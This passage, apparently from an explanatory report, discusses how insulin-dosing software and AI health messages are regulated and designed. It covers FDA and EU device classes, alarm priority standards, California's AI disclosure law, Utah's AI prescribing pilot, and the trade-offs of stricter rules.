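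A fixed rule also lets a clinician approve the treatment in advance. The clinician can read "add 2 units if fasting glucose is between 140 and 180" and change it for a frail patient.

Recent evidence indicates that language models still make dosing mistakes. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, asked models about high glucose in children with type 1 diabetes. They looked for answers that advised giving insulin without clearly warning the caregiver to account for insulin still active from an earlier injection. Adding a second dose to the first can cause severely low glucose. All four models tested through programming interfaces and both tested through chat interfaces gave such answers, though how often depended on what the caregiver mentioned about meals and earlier doses. Dosing software can ensure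 that active insulin is considered by requiring the time and size of the last dose before it calculates a new one.

Separating the parts protects the calculation, but not the numbers that go in or come out. If the conversation software transcribes "sixty" as "one sixty", the rule will add 2 units for a patient who needs a lower dose. A linked glucose meter avoids this error. Dexcom Smart Basal also avoids it by taking readings directly from a sensor, although the user still logs the doses (Boyle, 2025, *FDA clears Dexcom Smart Basal for insulin optimization*). When patients speak their readings, the software should repeat the number and wait for them to confirm it.

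A language model can also make a correct dose wrong by changing "21 units" to "about 20 units", so the software should prevent the model from changing the sentence that states the dose.

### Reminder, advice or closed loop?

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help treat or diagnose disease, with some exceptions. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and class III is the highest. For some low-risk software, it uses *enforcement discretion*, which means the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules even though the software may legally be a device.

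| Example | What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|---|
| "Time for your evening insulin" | Repeats a schedule that someone has already set | Enforcement discretion |
| "Try a short walk after lunch" | Coaches the patient | Usually enforcement discretion |
| "Take 21 units tonight" | Calculates a new dose | Class II for UpDoc, by prescription only |
| A pump raises the flow of insulin | Calculates and delivers the dose | Class II for automated insulin controllers |

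The FDA's *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply* describes reminders as "simple prompting" that helps people keep to a dosing schedule. The same category covers coaching on weight, exercise and nutrition, including for people with diabetes, as long as the software does not suggest a specific treatment.

The boundary depends on what the software does, so a small change in a message can cross it. "Take your usual 24 units" repeats a clinician's decision, while "Take 21 units tonight" is a new decision. A single update could turn a reminder app into a dose calculator.

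The regulatory category also does not always match the danger to a particular patient. "Eat more leafy greens" is nutrition coaching, so it would probably fall under enforcement discretion even when an app sends it to someone on warfarin. Developers of lightly regulated apps have to check for such conflicts themselves.

US rules are stricter for software that advises patients than for software that advises professionals. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if, among other conditions, a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) confirms that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers does not qualify for this exclusion. It gives the example of an app that helps a patient calculate a mealtime insulin dose from food, glucose and planned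 exercise. The app counts as a device because its user is not a professional and the decision is urgent. The guidance isn't legally binding, and the FDA may still choose not to enforce device requirements under its other policies.

This distinction makes sense because a nurse can notice that a dose looks wrong for a patient they know. That check works only if the nurse has time for it, so the guidance does not extend the exclusion to software for urgent decisions, even if its users are professionals. The guidance also treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses such patterns remains a device. A walking app that bases its advice on glucose sensor readings is therefore harder to classify than one that only counts steps.

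UpDoc and SmartAdjust both reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. UpDoc's company compared it with d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator. The regulation that covers both calculators is titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator" because the FDA wrote it for lung tests.

If a message can be an actuator, UpDoc closes a control loop as a pump does, but more slowly and through a person. US law instead treats UpDoc as a calculator. UpDoc and SmartAdjust differ more in their evidence than in their regulatory class. The FDA reviewed a study of SmartAdjust in which patients' glucose control improved compared with before the study, with no serious adverse events related to the technology. UpDoc did not need such a study. A patient can question an odd dose before injecting it,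 which a pump cannot do, but many patients will trust the app.

European law distinguishes more sharply between advice and automatic control. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Rule 22 puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III. An insulin app could therefore face a stricter review in Europe than in the United States, depending on how serious the assessors judge its worst plausible error to be.

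### What the alarm standard requires

Dose software also has to warn about dangerous readings. IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on electrical medical equipment. It requires manufacturers to set an alarm's priority according to how bad the harm could be and how soon it could develop:

| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
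| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

"Prompt" means someone usually has enough time to act, and "immediate" means they usually do not. "Glucose 58 mg/dL and falling" would probably be high priority for a sleeping patient, because severe low glucose can kill but there is normally time to eat sugar. A late refill would not need an alarm. High-priority alarms use a flashing red light and medium-priority ones a flashing yellow light, each with its own pattern of sounds, so staff can tell them apart from across a room.

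The standard also covers alarms sent to another device, such as a nurse's pager. A system that people rely on for these alarms must detect when the connection fails. This requirement addresses the silent failures that the FDA has warned about in phone apps. But the standard applies to medical electrical equipment, so it does not automatically cover an app on an ordinary phone. Its table is still a useful guide for app developers, who can otherwise use the same buzz for a low-glucose warning and a wellness tip.

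### Rules on messages that AI writes

Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has covered hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include instructions for reaching a human and a notice that AI generated it. The notice goes at the start of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout a chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed.

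The law requires a notice based on how software produces the words, not on how much harm they could do. A correct sentence from a language model therefore needs a notice, but a fixed template that gives the wrong insulin dose does not. The law also accepts human review in place of a notice, although reviewers often miss errors in fluent drafts. Patients cannot learn from a notice whether 21 units is the right dose, though it can make them more careful and give them someone to call.

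The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, which took effect in August 2026 and, unlike the Californian law, is not specific to health care. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's separate requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices apply later.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone further by letting AI issue prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October 2026, for acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans. In the acne pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health can choose from a short list of topical treatments.

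Physician review loosens in three stages, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement of the technology. Laws that the agreement does not expressly waive still apply, and patients who are physically harmed can seek legal remedies under them.

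Acne cream is a sensible place to try this, because a physician can usually still correct a mistake found a few days later. The same number of prescriptions would be too few for insulin, because even if reviewers found no dangerous errors among 500, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. Reviewing an insulin dose afterwards may also be too late, since the patient could have severe low blood sugar the same night.

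In UpDoc, the clinician's main decision is to approve the rule before the first dose. The clinician then receives the cases that the rule cannot handle. This approach suits a treatment with a well-tested formula better than one that depends on judging a photograph or a long medical history.

### How strict should the rules be?

Strict rules can harm patients by delaying a useful product. *Type 2 Diabetes*, a review for family doctors, puts the number of US adults with a diagnosis at more than 29 million and estimates that up to 15% of cases need insulin, which would be over four million people. Doctors can adjust their doses as often as every two or three days, but Nayak and colleagues note that adjustments typically happen at clinic visits three to six months apart. Seven changes would then take nearly two years, whereas the voice assistant made about seven in eight weeks. (A doctor might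 make larger changes at each visit, but that carries its own risk of lows.)

Visits also take patients' time and money. In the MITI trial, patients typically spent 45 minutes travelling each way and 39 minutes in the waiting room, and 61% had to pay a fee. A rule that kept such programmes off the market would leave many of these patients with high glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over time.

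The case for stricter rules is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose an update accidentally changes the limit for a low reading from 70 to 60 mg/dL. If 1% of 10,000 users have a reading in the sixties each morning, 100 people a day will not be told to cut their dose, and some may be told to increase it. A nurse who misremembered the limit would affect far fewer people. In the MITI trial, the nurse had one to five patients to call on a typical Thursday. Patients and clinicians might also take days to notice the software's mistake, because each would see only one slightly odd dose.

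When software repeats the same mistake for every patient, developers can also correct it for everyone at once, while retraining a thousand nurses takes months. This helps most when they find the mistake quickly, so regulators should ask for more than pre-release tests. A company could send each update to a few hundred patients first, compare their rate of low glucose readings with everyone else's, and stop the update automatically if their rate rises.

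The strictest requirements should apply to the dose calculation, the numbers entered into it and the dose in the final message. A greeting or a suggestion to walk does not need the same review, provided the software cannot use it to change a treatment. For a product like UpDoc, regulators could reasonably accept an established titration rule without a new trial but still require a study of the conversation. The study could compare the readings patients reported with those stored in their meters, and count how often the difference would have changed the dose.
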